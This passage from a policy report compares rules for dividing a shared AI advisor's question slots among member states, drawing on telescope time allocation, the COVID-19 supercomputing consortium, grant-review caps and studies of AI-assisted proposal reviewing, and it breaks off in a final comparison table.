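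Requests of different sizes create a similar problem. For grants of different amounts, Goldberg and colleagues suggest entering a large request as several identical copies, but they warn that applicants might then misstate their costs. A member that said its question needed three slots would get three tickets, so the operator would have to check whether the question needed that many slots.

The formula suggested earlier for fixed shares, half equal and half by contribution, would also work for lottery tickets. Members would still gain nothing by splitting their questions. But the largest member could raise its chance of winning each slot from 30 to about 37 per cent by joining as two members, so the others would need a veto over new members.

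## Reserves for urgent requests

Committee rankings and lotteries usually run on a fixed schedule. An astronomer who missed Webb's deadline on 15 October 2025 had to wait almost a year for the next one. Some exploding stars fade within weeks, and an epidemic can reach many countries before a committee finishes reviewing proposals. Observatories and computing centres therefore let a few requests skip the regular competition.

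### How observatories make room for surprises

A director can award discretionary time at any point in the year. Webb's director may hold back up to 10 per cent of the telescope's time, according to STScI's *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time*. A 2016 planning presentation at the Royal Observatory Edinburgh put this at no more than 877 hours a year. ALMA's limit is 5 per cent, or about 215 of the 4,300 hours on its main array in the latest round, according to *ALMA Capability*, a guide from KASI, South Korea's astronomy institute. A standing committee with members from the observatory and all four regions advises ALMA's director.

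Requests for discretionary time on Webb are usually for less than 15 hours. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* requires a team to explain why it could not have applied at the last deadline and cannot wait for the next. NRAO's *Director's Discretionary Time* requires the same explanation for time on its radio telescopes. STScI staff reject requests that are not urgent. Outside reviewers, ideally four, then grade the rest without knowing who sent them and say whether only Webb could do the work. The review takes at least five days and typically about three weeks.

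An approved observation may also have to interrupt the telescope's schedule. STScI calls an observation "disruptive" if the team needs it within 3 to 14 days of approval, and "ultra-disruptive" if they need it within 2 or 3 days. Staff rarely agree to the shortest deadlines because these are very hard to meet. Even when they do, at least a week passes between the request and the observation.

Teams can avoid most of this wait by applying before the event happens. In a *target of opportunity* request, a team describes an event it expects, such as the next nearby supernova, and the observatory approves the plan in advance. When the event occurs, the team sends a trigger. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that Webb's Cycle 5 includes seven such programmes, with 31 ordinary activations and one disruptive activation. In August 2025 Hubble observed a possible kilonova, the glow from a collision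 involving a neutron star, 23.5 hours after the trigger. The previous record was 34 hours (Watkins and Roman-Duval, 2026, *Fall 2025 Meeting of Hubble Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)*).

Some requests are not emergencies but would lose much of their value in a six-month wait. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (Mason, Côté and colleagues, 2014) explains that Gemini received many discretionary requests that were not really urgent, risky or likely to have a high impact, but came from keen astronomers with good ideas. Gemini designed a monthly competition for them, with a pilot planned for January 2015. It set aside three nights a month, about 10 per cent of the time on one telescope, and chose distributed peer review, as ALMA later did. Applicants would hear the result in less than three weeks, and observing could start about a month after the deadline.

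A monthly competition may attract too few requests to be selective. Gemini therefore planned to award no more than 30 per cent of the hours requested. If 23 hours were available and astronomers asked for only 50, it would award 15.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 later rose to 3.1 per cent, but nobody knew how much damage it could do. In visible light, a small, shiny asteroid looks much like a large, dark one, so its diameter could have been from 40 to 90 metres. ESA's *Why is asteroid 2024 YR4 important?* (2025) explains that Webb could get a better estimate by measuring the asteroid's heat. Time was short because the asteroid would soon be too faint for telescopes on Earth and would not return to view until 2028.

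An international team led by Andrew Rivkin of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, including staff from NASA and ESA's Planetary Defence Office, asked for about four hours on the Webb telescope to observe the asteroid 2024 YR4. *JWST Observations of Potential Impactor 2024 YR4* (Rivkin, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team applied on 29 January 2025 and STScI accepted the proposal seven days later. The asteroid did not enter the part of the sky that Webb can observe until 8 March, and the telescope observed it on 26 March.

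The next day the team reported a diameter of 60 metres, give or take 7, and a 92 per cent chance that the asteroid was wider than 50 metres. Space agencies had already agreed that an asteroid of that size would be large enough for their joint planning group to consider a mission against it.

By then astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth, so the measurement was no longer needed to plan a defence. STScI could not have known this when it granted the time, and the precaution used only four hours, less than half a per cent of the yearly maximum for discretionary time.

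The asteroid still had a small chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Rivkin and Julien de Wit of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won more discretionary time, and Webb observed the asteroid again in February 2026, when the asteroid was 4 billion times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye. Its new position showed that it would miss the Moon, according to NASA (2026). No other telescope could have settled the question before 2028.

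The decision to observe 2024 YR4 was unusually easy because the request was small, only Webb could do the work, and everyone on Earth had an interest in the answer.

### Supercomputers for COVID-19

In March 2020 many computing centres wanted to help researchers studying the new coronavirus, but each was making its own arrangements. IBM began discussing a joint effort on 11 March and approached the White House on 17 March. Within a week, IBM, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had created the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. It received its first proposal on 24 March and started its first project two days later (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*).

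The founders saved time by declaring that they would provide computing free of charge and at their own risk, instead of signing formal legal agreements. They also used an application system that the National Science Foundation already ran for nearly 2,000 requests a year. Within months the consortium grew to 43 members, including technology companies, US government laboratories, universities and centres in Japan, South Korea and Europe. Their machines had a combined capacity of more than 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion calculations a second, up from 300 petaflops at the start.

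Expert reviewers met every day at 11 a.m. That afternoon, a second committee matched the projects they recommended to machines, and a team could start computing as early as the next morning, according to PSC. NERSC set aside up to 1.25 million node-hours on its Cori supercomputer and said turnaround was usually one to two days.

Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reports that by 1 July the consortium had received more than 148 proposals and approved 78. INCITE approves about the same share of proposals, but its applicants wait more than seven months between the deadline and the start of an award. The consortium's speed therefore probably owed more to its daily meetings and working application system than to its approval rate.

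The consortium eventually supported more than 115 projects. By the end of 2021 they had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other results. One team helped identify two compounds that went into clinical trials, and California's health department published another team's forecasts of demand for hospital beds. But Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". The projects closest to patients were the least successful. Their teams often had less experience with supercomputers, could not get enough patient data and lacked connections to the people treating patients.

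The consortium also accepted only work that researchers could publish, which probably excluded some companies' work on treatments. It had no common accounts, so its organisers could not easily see how much computing the projects used. Brase and his co-authors helped run the consortium, which makes their criticisms more persuasive than their praise. Nobody can say how many of the results would have appeared without the consortium, since some members had begun offering computing for COVID-19 research before they joined.

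The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates US science policy, acknowledged in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) that moving machines and staff to pandemic work delayed other research. It proposed a permanent reserve modelled partly on the merchant ships that the US military can call on in wartime.

A programme office would write criteria for starting and ending an emergency and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve the criteria and each activation, including activations for unforeseen crises. Computing centres would need about 20 per cent more capacity, which they could use for ordinary work between emergencies. In its response to the government's consultation, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that centres should not be able to withdraw their machines when they were needed in an emergency. The owners of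 a shared advisor might want the same rule for a member that supplied the advisor's chips or checkers.

### When a reserve serves other purposes

A director can also use discretionary time for projects that are not urgent. In 2024 STScI's director, Jennifer Lotz, committed about 500 hours on Webb and 250 Hubble orbits to Rocky Worlds, a survey that looks for atmospheres on rocky planets around small, cool stars. The Webb time would cover 125 requests the size of the first one for 2024 YR4. It is also more than half of the maximum annual reserve, though STScI has spread the survey over more than a year.

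The project Lotz chose was the top recommendation of a working group that had gathered astronomers' views (*Rocky Worlds Status Report 2 Dec 2025*, 2025). STScI also appointed a science advisory council (Cowing, 2024, *STScI Presents the Rocky Worlds Director’s Discretionary Time (DDT) Science Advisory Council*), which recommends which planets to observe. STScI promised to announce further targets at least six weeks before the Cycle 5 deadline (*Rocky Worlds DDT Updates*, 2025), which gave other teams time to plan around them. Still, STScI's own staff carry out the survey, so the institute both awards the time and uses it.

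Such projects can be valuable. An earlier director used discretionary time for the Hubble Deep Field, a long look at a tiny patch of sky that revealed thousands of distant galaxies. In Webb's first year, 530 discretionary hours went to 13 teams whose data became public immediately, so that other astronomers could learn how to use the telescope. Rocky Worlds has not prevented urgent work, since astronomers made the second set of observations of 2024 YR4 while the survey was under way.

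The definition of an urgent request has also widened. In 2024 STScI introduced "discovery" requests, for observations that would greatly speed up research but, by its definition, are not time-critical. STScI has since tightened its checks. Under its *Cycle 4 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals*, staff began rejecting requests they did not consider urgent before reviewers saw them. The rules in force since July 2026 add that a discovery request sent soon after a regular deadline needs "indisputable evidence" that it could not have been sent earlier.

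STScI presented further changes to the policy on discretionary time at the JWST Users Committee meeting in December 2025 (STScI, *The 19th Meeting of the JWST Users Committee (JSTUC)*, 2025). The committee also discussed target-of-opportunity programmes for the whole community and a working group on using discretionary time for long-term monitoring. It discussed Rocky Worlds and the community programmes again in May 2026 (STScI, *The Report from the 20th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available*, 2026).

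A shared advisor's owners could avoid some of this confusion by giving emergencies and the director's projects separate budgets. A director who wanted a large project would then have no reason to call it urgent, and unused emergency slots could go to the regular competition. (The worked comparison in a later section sets the size of the reserve.)

### What an urgent question should have to show

The owners would first need to publish a definition of an emergency. They could start with the observatories' two questions, about the last deadline and the next, then also ask whether serious harm would occur before the next regular award and whether an answer could change what someone does about it. The last test would exclude a question about an earthquake that was already over, unless the answer could help with aftershocks or rescue.

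Numbers agreed in advance would make the definition harder to broaden. The space agencies chose the 50-metre threshold before anyone discovered 2024 YR4, so they could not have chosen it to suit that asteroid. Members could similarly agree that a new virus counts as an emergency once independent laboratories confirm that it is spreading in two countries.

Members could also prepare questions in advance, as astronomers do for targets of opportunity. For an epidemic, they might draft ten questions on how the virus spreads, which existing drugs might work and when to close schools. The operator could screen these and find suitable checkers before an outbreak. Once an outbreak met the agreed threshold, members would add the details of the virus and ask. For unexpected crises, a panel would decide each case, which would take longer.

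Checking capacity would limit how many answers an emergency channel could deliver. In the running example, an answer takes 160 hours to check. If a checker can work 20 hours over two days, checking one answer in that time takes eight people. All 400 checkers could clear only 50 answers in two days, even if the work divided perfectly and everything else stopped. The consortium's trouble with patient data suggests that the owners should also arrange access to information beforehand and practise using it.

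### Who decides, and who pays

A member's delegate should not decide whether that member or a rival has an emergency. Each week, the owners could draw three scientists by lot from outside the member states and put them on call to decide requests within 12 hours. Any of the operator's staff who helped write a request should not take part in the decision. One of the 18 scientists who reported the size of 2024 YR4 worked at STScI, which had granted the telescope time. That overlap matters little for an asteroid that threatened everyone, but it would matter a great deal if an official on loan from one government helped approve that government's question.

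A repayment rule would discourage false alarms without asking anyone to judge motives. Suppose an urgent answer is worth *v* to a member, and the member must give up *r* ordinary slots next year, each worth *w* to it. Claiming an emergency is worthwhile only if

*v* > *rw*.

If *r* is 2, a member gains by claiming an emergency only when the answer is worth more than the two questions it would give up. Most real emergencies would easily meet this condition, but a question that was merely inconvenient to delay would not. The repaid slots could go first to members whose questions had to wait.

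Giving up two slots for each urgent one would deter a large member less than a small one. In the running example, the largest member has 1,120 of the 2,800 slots reserved for members, and the smallest has 140. If each used 50 urgent slots and gave up 100 in return, the largest would lose 9 per cent of its slots for the year and the smallest 71 per cent. The largest could also drop its least useful questions, so *w* would be lower for it. A small country might therefore hesitate to ask for help in a real epidemic.

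Members could share the loss of slots to a real emergency that threatened several of them. If they divided 50 slots according to their contributions, the largest member would give up 20 and the smallest 2.5. If an emergency affected only the member who asked, the owners could cap the slots it had to return each year at a quarter of its yearly slots. The smallest member would then take about three years to return 100 slots.

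The panel should judge afterwards whether the claim was reasonable given what the member knew at the time. If it judged by hindsight, it would have to call 2024 YR4 a false alarm, and members would learn to wait until a danger was certain.

### Sharing the answer

Astronomers who use discretionary time usually give up exclusive early access to their data. Webb's discretionary data normally become public at once, and KASI lists no exclusive period for ALMA's discretionary data. The advisor's owners could likewise release every urgent answer to all members immediately. A member would then gain little by presenting a commercial question as an emergency, because its competitors would get the answer too.

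Immediate release would sometimes be dangerous. If hackers were attacking a country's hospitals, the advisor's answer might describe a flaw that the hospitals had not yet repaired. The panel could let the asker keep such details private until the repair was finished, up to a limit of 30 days, while other members received instructions for protecting their own systems. The consortium's experience with private companies shows that requiring complete openness can keep out useful work.

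### A strong member calls its own security an emergency

Suppose the largest member sees a rival moving troops and asks for 50 urgent slots to plan its response. If the definition includes any "threat to national security", the request probably qualifies. The panel could not easily check the claim, because the evidence would be secret. Having to give back 100 slots would not discourage a state that believed it might soon be at war.

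Releasing the answers would be a much stronger deterrent. A rival in the group would learn the plan, and other members might pass the answers to a rival outside it. The largest member would probably rather use its own slots. But it would also press for an exception to the release rule, and an exception for national security would remove most of the protection.

The owners could keep military and diplomatic questions out of the emergency reserve. Instead, each member could move 2 per cent of its own slots to the front of the queue every year without giving a reason. The largest member could move about 22 slots and the smallest about 3. Screeners would still refuse forbidden questions, but nobody would have to decide whether a government's fears were genuine.

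Members would still be unequal in a crisis. If the largest member used all 22 at once and wanted answers in two days, it would occupy 44 per cent of the checkers. A weekly limit of five would reduce that to 10 per cent, but a member with a real security crisis would then have to wait for some of its answers. A confirmed epidemic could still take precedence over all of them.

A strong member could also pressure the operator, and in an emergency even a two-week delay like the one British AI testers faced would be too long. The owners could make interference harder by giving the panel direct control of the queue for urgent questions. They could also publish the time of each urgent request and decision, so that other members would notice within hours if the operator had not carried out a decision.

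## Limits on the number and size of requests

Expert panels, lotteries and urgent reserves all need people to read the requests, and those people read less carefully when there are more of them to read. Observatories and research funders are therefore looking for ways to reduce the number of requests. AI has made this more pressing because it can help people write requests faster, and some funders have also begun using it to review them.

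### More requests, noisier reviews

Merrifield and Saari reported in 2009 that requests to ESO had doubled in about a decade, from roughly 500 to more than 1,000 every half-year. A reviewer with 113 requests could spend perhaps 20 minutes on each and could not keep grades consistent from the first to the last. They warned that applicants who notice luck playing a larger part "buy more lottery tickets" by sending more requests, which makes the reviewing even more rushed.

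Patat's model of reviewers' errors at ESO, described earlier, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that the quality of requests follows a bell curve, and that an observatory gets 1,000 requests, sends each to six reviewers and accepts 100. The number of requests then doubles, but the telescope time does not. In this table, a strong request is one better than 95 per cent of the others.

| Situation | Reviewers per request | Success rate | Chance for a strong request | Chance for an average request |
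|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 6 | 10% | 55% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 requests, twice the reviewers | 6 | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 requests, same reviewers | 3 | 5% | 25% | 0.9% |

If the observatory doesn't recruit more reviewers, an average request is nearly five times as likely to succeed as it would be with careful review. One strong request is then worth fewer than 30 average ones, instead of about 150. Few astronomers would write 30 requests by hand to get the same result as one good one, but more might do it if a machine could write them.

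### Budgets that grow with demand

Webb's panels get hours in proportion to the hours requested from them, which gives applicants another reason to ask for more. Suppose a health panel and an energy panel divide 100 of the shared advisor's question slots in the same way. If each receives 500 requests, each gets 50 slots and accepts one request in ten. If the energy panel's requests rise to 1,000, it gets 67 slots and the health panel gets 33, although the health questions are as good as before. Health ministries can win their slots back by also sending 1,000 requests. Each panel then has 50 slots again but accepts only one request in twenty, and the reviewers have twice as much to read as they did at the start.

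A single astronomer gains little from this. In the earlier example, where Webb's panels had 5,000 hours for 60,000 hours of requests, one more 40-hour request would add about three hours to its panel's budget, and everyone in the field would compete for them. A state could keep much more of the gain. If the five members each sent 2,880 requests and divided the common pool's 1,200 slots in proportion to them, each would get 240 slots. If only one member doubled its requests, it would get 400.

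Larger requests have the same effect as more requests, because Webb's formula counts hours. How time is divided between small and large projects also depends on demand, according to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*. The owners of a shared advisor could stop the race by fixing each field's budget for several years, but the budgets would then adjust slowly to real changes in need.

### Webb's record year

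Astronomers submitted 1,173 requests for Webb's Cycle 1 and 2,377 for Cycle 4, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. They submitted 2,930 for Cycle 5, 23 per cent more than for Cycle 4. Cowing (2025) reports in *Another Record Proposal Submission From JWST Observers* that the average request has also been getting longer.

STScI does not appear to have published a count of requests for Cycle 6, which closed on 30 September 2026, but it expected so many that it changed the review in advance. Most requests for 20 to 50 hours now go to reviewers who grade them separately, without a meeting. In Cycle 5, a panel might have discussed the 40-hour planet request described earlier, but in Cycle 6 it would not. ALMA's old panels agreed more after talking, so this change may make Webb's results somewhat noisier, as Merrifield and Saari feared.

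Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn applicants that Webb's selection "is not a lottery" in which sending more requests improves the odds. They add, as an anecdote, that the people who led the most requests in Cycle 5 won nothing. This is weak evidence that prolific applicants write worse requests, because bad luck could also explain it. About 9 per cent of all requests succeeded, so someone who sent five ordinary requests would have had a 63 per cent chance of winning nothing, and someone who sent ten would have had a 39 per cent chance.

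### What is known about AI-written requests

Some astronomers use AI to write requests. STScI allows this if the team says which AI program it used and how, and disqualifies teams that fail to disclose their use of AI or that cite papers the AI made up. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz list problems with AI among the reasons for disqualifications and warnings in Cycle 5, but don't say how many requests were involved. A team that concealed its use of AI and checked the references would be hard to catch.

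It is much less certain that AI caused the surge. Requests to Webb have risen in every cycle, and Universe Today suggests that astronomers think of more projects as they get to know the telescope. British research funders also now receive a very large number of applications. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that some people partly blame AI, but tighter finances have also put researchers under more pressure to win grants and left fewer grants to apply for. AI probably contributed in both cases, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

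### Making applicants review

Merrifield and Saari intended compulsory reviewing partly to discourage people from sending too many requests, since those who send the most also have to review the most. At ALMA, a team must do about seven hours of reviewing for each extra request it submits.

It is unclear how many requests this reviewing duty discourages. The hours requested for each available hour on ALMA's main array still rose from 7 to 8.7 between 2025 and 2026. The duty depends on the number of requests, so a team that asks for 40 hours instead of 20 does no extra reviewing.

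STScI has told the leaders of Cycle 6 requests for time on Webb that they may have to review requests in Cycle 7 or find a willing colleague on their team to do it. It also reports that Webb's users' committee has made recommendations on a hybrid form of distributed review. Reviewing a year later would have one advantage over ALMA's system, since applicants would not be ranking requests that compete with the ones they have just submitted. But STScI would already have decided on an applicant's request by then, so if they failed to review, it would have to penalise their next one.

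Review duty would do little to limit how many requests a state sends. If the shared advisor's largest member sent 1,000 extra requests, it would owe about 6,700 hours of reviewing, the work of roughly four full-time people for a year. It would also supply 1,000 more sets of rankings, which could give it more influence over rival questions unless the owners limited how many reviewers from one member could judge each request.

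### Copies and padding

When STScI finds nearly identical requests from one team, it may disqualify every copy. Suppose a request has a 9 per cent chance of success, and sending a second copy to another panel would raise this to 17 per cent. If STScI removed only the extra copy, the team would lose nothing by trying. Because STScI can remove both, the second copy is worth sending only if the chance of STScI catching it is less than about half.

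Duplicate questions would be harder to spot than duplicate telescope requests, which have to name their target. An AI model could rewrite a question about grain prices as one about shipping, bread or drought. Reviewers should also not punish two members that happen to ask the same thing.

Applicants can pad a single request too. Merrifield complained about astronomers who asked to observe 317 stars without showing why 12 would not do. If a committee usually cuts requests by one-fifth, a team that needs 40 hours is tempted to ask for 50. CRANE (2026), a British network that funds research on cybersecurity, told applicants that it would not partly fund a project whose budget was too large for its aims, so a team that pads its budget risks getting nothing.

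Size classes can also reward teams for requesting more time than they need. In Webb's Cycle 5, oversubscription was 14.2:1 for requests of 20 to 50 hours and 11.3:1 for the next larger class. A team that needed 48 hours might have had better odds if it had asked for 51, though it could not have known these ratios beforehand.

### Machines as reviewers

If AI can write requests, it might also help to review them. In *AstroReview*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a language model plays several reviewers, combines their reports and then checks the result for errors. They tested it on the abstracts of 13,411 successful Hubble requests. Rejected requests are confidential, so the team made substitutes by deleting about a third of the sentences in the successful ones, shuffling the rest and replacing some instrument names and numbers with vague words.

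The system approved 87 per cent of the original abstracts and 53 per cent of the damaged ones. A single simulated reviewer approved 80 per cent of the originals but rejected more of the damaged ones. Across both groups, the single reviewer was right 69 per cent of the time and the full system 67 per cent, so the additional steps mainly made the reviews more lenient. The test may be unfair to the system, because a damaged abstract still describes a project that was good enough to win.

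Wang and colleagues then had the same model draft requests and revise them in response to its own reviews. The acceptance rate rose from about 33 per cent to 99 per cent after one revision. No astronomer judged whether the science had improved, and the average score fell by about a point in the same revision, so the result is hard to interpret. It may show only that a model can write text that another copy of itself will accept. Applicants with access to the reviewers' model could do this before submitting, and the model would then approve nearly all their requests.

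A more realistic test used 2,267 applications to two British research councils. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared scores from six freely downloadable models with those of the original reviewers. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 between the members themselves.

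Yusuf suggests that such scores might help identify the weakest applications. A correlation of 0.26 would justify rejecting only a small share of them. If scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the tenth that the model scored lowest would remove about 5 per cent of the applications that human reviewers put in their top quarter. Rejecting the lowest-scoring half would remove about 36 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent if half were rejected at random. The models in both studies were much weaker than the best available in late 2026, which may well do better.

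CRANE had up to £580,000 to award in 2026, in grants of at most £50,000. Under its rules, it could use AI in the initial assessment, but reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a human panel would make the final ranking decisions. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any human read them. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

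The promise about the final ranking did not protect those applicants, because a human panel can't correct a mistake in an application it never sees. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder that supports CRANE, announced eight measures that month to speed up its own decisions, including AI-assisted assessment. It also promised to keep human judgement central to those decisions.

### Could the shared advisor rank its own questions?

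By assumption, the shared advisor would be more capable than human experts, so the weak results of today's small models are poor evidence of how well it could review. It could read all 14,400 requests in the running example within days and apply the same standard throughout. It could also estimate how much computing each question needed and notice when two questions differed only in wording.

Members would find the advisor's ranking of requests much harder to check than its answers, many of which eventually prove right or wrong. To rank a request about one country's dam against a request about another's vaccine, the advisor would have to weigh the two countries' interests, and the weights would come from its training and instructions. Members would therefore have to trust the people who trained it, the people who wrote its instructions, and the operator, who could change the training or the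 instructions.

Members could test the advisor for some kinds of favouritism because, unlike a human reviewer, it can assess the same request again without remembering the first time. They could take 500 old requests, change only the name of the country asking, and see whether the ranking changed. They could also compare digital fingerprints of the tested model and the one in use to check that nobody had swapped it. Changing the names would not reveal subtler biases. For example, an advisor that always put shipping above farming would favour members with large ports, whatever name was on the request.

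A member might also use one of its slots to ask the advisor how to write requests that it would rank highly. AstroReview's jump from 33 to 99 per cent suggests that this might work well, and a strong member would have more slots for it. The owners could forbid such questions, but a member with a similar model of its own could still practise on that model.

The owners could safely give the advisor a smaller role. It could flag duplicates, estimate costs and point out questions that an ordinary AI model could answer, all of which people can check. Human reviewers would still rank the requests. If the owners also let the advisor reject the weakest tenth of requests, reviewers could read a random 100 of the 1,440 rejected. With five reviewers per request, this would take about 330 hours and would show roughly how many good questions the advisor was rejecting.

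### A limit that binds the member

Many organisations limit how much one person can submit. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health set a limit of six applications a year for each lead researcher, after one had sent more than 40 in a single round. STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, allows each author five papers. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. Despite the cap, the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier meetings. A per-person cap stops one person from overwhelming the reviewers, but it doesn't limit how many people apply.

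Limiting how many requests each person can lead might do little harm to good applicants. The 254 requests that succeeded in Webb's Cycle 5 had 240 different leaders, so a limit of one per leader would have excluded at most 14 of those requests. Such a limit might not reduce the reviewers' work much either. Hubble's Cycle 34 had 884 requests from 672 leaders, so a limit of one would have removed at most 24 per cent of them, and fewer if colleagues had led the extra requests instead. CRANE partly prevents this by letting each person lead only one request and be named on no more than two.

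A per-person cap on requests would hardly limit a state, because a government can appoint as many applicants as it likes. The cap would look equal but would favour members with more people. If the shared advisor's owners allowed five requests per scientist, a member with 10,000 scientists could send 50,000 requests, while one with 100 could send 500.

British funders have a better model, applying most of their limits to institutions. Salmon describes a UKRI competition that capped each institution's applications according to its number of research staff, and another that allowed each institution to lead only one. The shared advisor's owners could similarly give each member a total number of requests and let the member decide who uses them. They should count the slots requested as well as the requests, or members would combine their questions into larger requests.

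Suppose members could together ask for three slots for every one in the common pool. They would send at most 3,600 requests instead of 14,400, and reviewing time would fall from 48,000 hours to 12,000. If the owners divided half of this allowance equally and the other half by contribution, the largest member could send 1,080 requests and the smallest 450. A member could still send extra questions through an ally, but the ally would have to give up some of its own requests.

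Each government would then have to choose among its own ministries' questions. A UKRI-commissioned review of peer review warns that limits on institutions shift work onto them, and some have less experience selecting projects. A small state might choose badly, or give every request to its most powerful ministry. But it could drop weak or sensitive questions without showing them to the other members, as the US nuclear weapons laboratories can when they rank their own projects.

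The owners should also set the limit well before the deadline. UKRI opened one fellowship competition with a warning that it might start limiting applications if it received more than it could assess. If members of a shared advisor read such a warning, they would have good reason to send as many requests as possible before the limit took effect.

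## Four allocation rules compared on one example

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule would matter. Suppose five members, A to E, own the shared advisor and pay 50, 25, 15, 8 and 2 per cent of its costs. These contributions are more unequal than in the running example, and the advisor can take far fewer questions, only 1,000 a year. Together the members send in 7,000 requests, seven for each question slot. Assume that the average quality of requests is the same for every member.

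| Member | Contribution | Requests | Merit ranking | Contribution shares | Equal shares | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3,900 | 557 | 500 | 200 | 315 |
| B | 25% | 1,500 | 214 | 250 | 200 | 202.5 |
| C | 15% | 900 | 129 | 150 | 200 | 157.5 |
| D | 8% | 500 | 71 | 80 | 200 | 126 |
| E | 2% | 200 | 29 | 20 | 200 | 99 |
| Reserve | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under merit ranking, experts rank all 7,000 requests together and accept the best 1,000, so each member wins a slot for about one request in seven. Contribution shares divide the slots according to what members pay, and equal shares give each member 200 slots.

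Under the mixed rule, the owners reserve 100 slots for emergencies and guarantee each member 50. They divide 450 by contribution and award the last 200 by lottery, with 100 entries per member. A gets its guaranteed 50 slots, 225 for its contribution and, on average, 40 from the lottery. In about 19 years out of 20, a member would win between 31 and 49 lottery slots, so luck would change these totals only a little.

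The floors and the lottery treat all members alike and together account for 450 of the 900 regular slots. On average, then, the mixed rule divides half of the regular slots equally and half by contribution.

### Judging the results by each idea of fairness

Members could want slots divided equally, according to contributions, or according to how much good each answer would do. We can compare the rules by counting how many slots would have to be reassigned to match each ideal. For the mixed rule, the count covers only the 900 regular slots.

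| Ideal | Merit ranking | Contribution shares | Equal shares | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 371 | 350 | 0 | 158 |
| Division by contribution | 66 | 0 | 350 | 158 |
| The best questions, whoever asks | 0 | 66 | 371 | 186 |

Merit ranking and contribution shares give similar results here only because members that pay more also ask more. The last row is calculated as if experts could rank the questions perfectly. Real panels disagree a great deal, so departing from their ranking would do less harm than the row shows. The lottery would also depart from the ranking in some cases, because it ignores differences between the requests entered.

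Under equal shares, E, the smallest member, gets a slot for every one of its 200 requests, including the worst, while A has to turn away 19 of every 20 of its own. Giving each state the same share also favors people in less populous states. If A has 300 million inhabitants and E has one million, E gets 300 times as many slots per person as A.

No rule in the table measures need directly. The owners could divide slots by claimed need, but members would exaggerate. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which creditors claim more money than a bankrupt firm has. Creditors will report honestly only if proving a true claim costs less than the smallest gain it could bring, and making a false claim costs more than the largest gain.

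A court's division of money in proportion to claims works only when proving a true claim is free and each false dollar costs the claimant at least a dollar. With five claimants, the most forgiving rule, which is related to one in the Talmud, works as long as honest proof costs no more than 20 per cent of the amount claimed and lying costs at least 80 per cent. A member could prove cheaply that it had an epidemic, since hospitals keep records, but it would struggle to prove that it needed an answer about a secret negotiation. Need is therefore easier to use in the emergency reserve than in the yearly division.

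### When the largest member doubles its requests

If A sent 7,800 requests instead of 3,900, and the new ones were as good as the old, it would win 716 slots under merit ranking, and the other four members' combined total would drop from 443 to 284. Even if each extra request were only half as likely to succeed, A would win about 654. A's total would not change under the other three rules.

If the other members responded in kind, they would start the race for slots described in the previous section. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) describes the same problem among shops ordering scarce goods from one supplier. If the supplier fills orders in proportion to their size, there may be no stable outcome, and a shop can justify any order above what it wants. Under uniform allocation, which gives every shop the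 same amount unless it asks for less, shops order what they want.

People are less consistent than the theory predicts. In experiments described by ZLC, a Spanish logistics institute, participants ordered their true demand 45 per cent of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10 per cent of the time under proportional allocation.

Cho and Tang (2014) explain that even uniform allocation can fail when shops compete for the same customers, because a shop may then inflate its order. States could inflate their requests in a similar way. If E had only 120 real questions, the owners might pass its other 80 slots to the other states under equal shares. E could invent 80 more questions to keep those slots from a rival.

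Lariviere and Cachon also prove in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that no rule that makes shops order honestly can maximise the shops' total profits. This suggests that the advisor's owners may have to accept some weaker questions if they want members to stop padding their requests.

The mixed rule resists padding only because each member has 100 lottery entries. If every request counted as a lottery entry, A would expect 386 slots in total, and doubling its requests would raise that total to 418.

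### Proxy members

A proxy member holds its own membership but uses its slots for another member. ALMA's rules create a mild incentive to do something similar, since a European team might have a better chance of getting telescope time with a Chilean leader.

Suppose A persuades two friendly states to join the shared advisor and shifts 1 per cent of total contributions from itself to each of them. A's bloc still pays 50 per cent, but there are now seven members. Under equal shares, each member gets 143 slots, so the bloc's total rises from 200 to 429.

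Under the mixed rule, the floors now take 350 slots, which leaves 350 to divide by contribution. The bloc gets 150 slots from three floors, 175 for its contributions and about 86 from the lottery, so its total rises from 315 to about 411. E's total drops from 99 to about 86, although E did nothing.

| What A does | Merit ranking | Contribution shares | Equal shares | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
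| Nothing | 557 | 500 | 200 | 315 |
| Doubles its requests | 716 | 500 | 200 | 315 |
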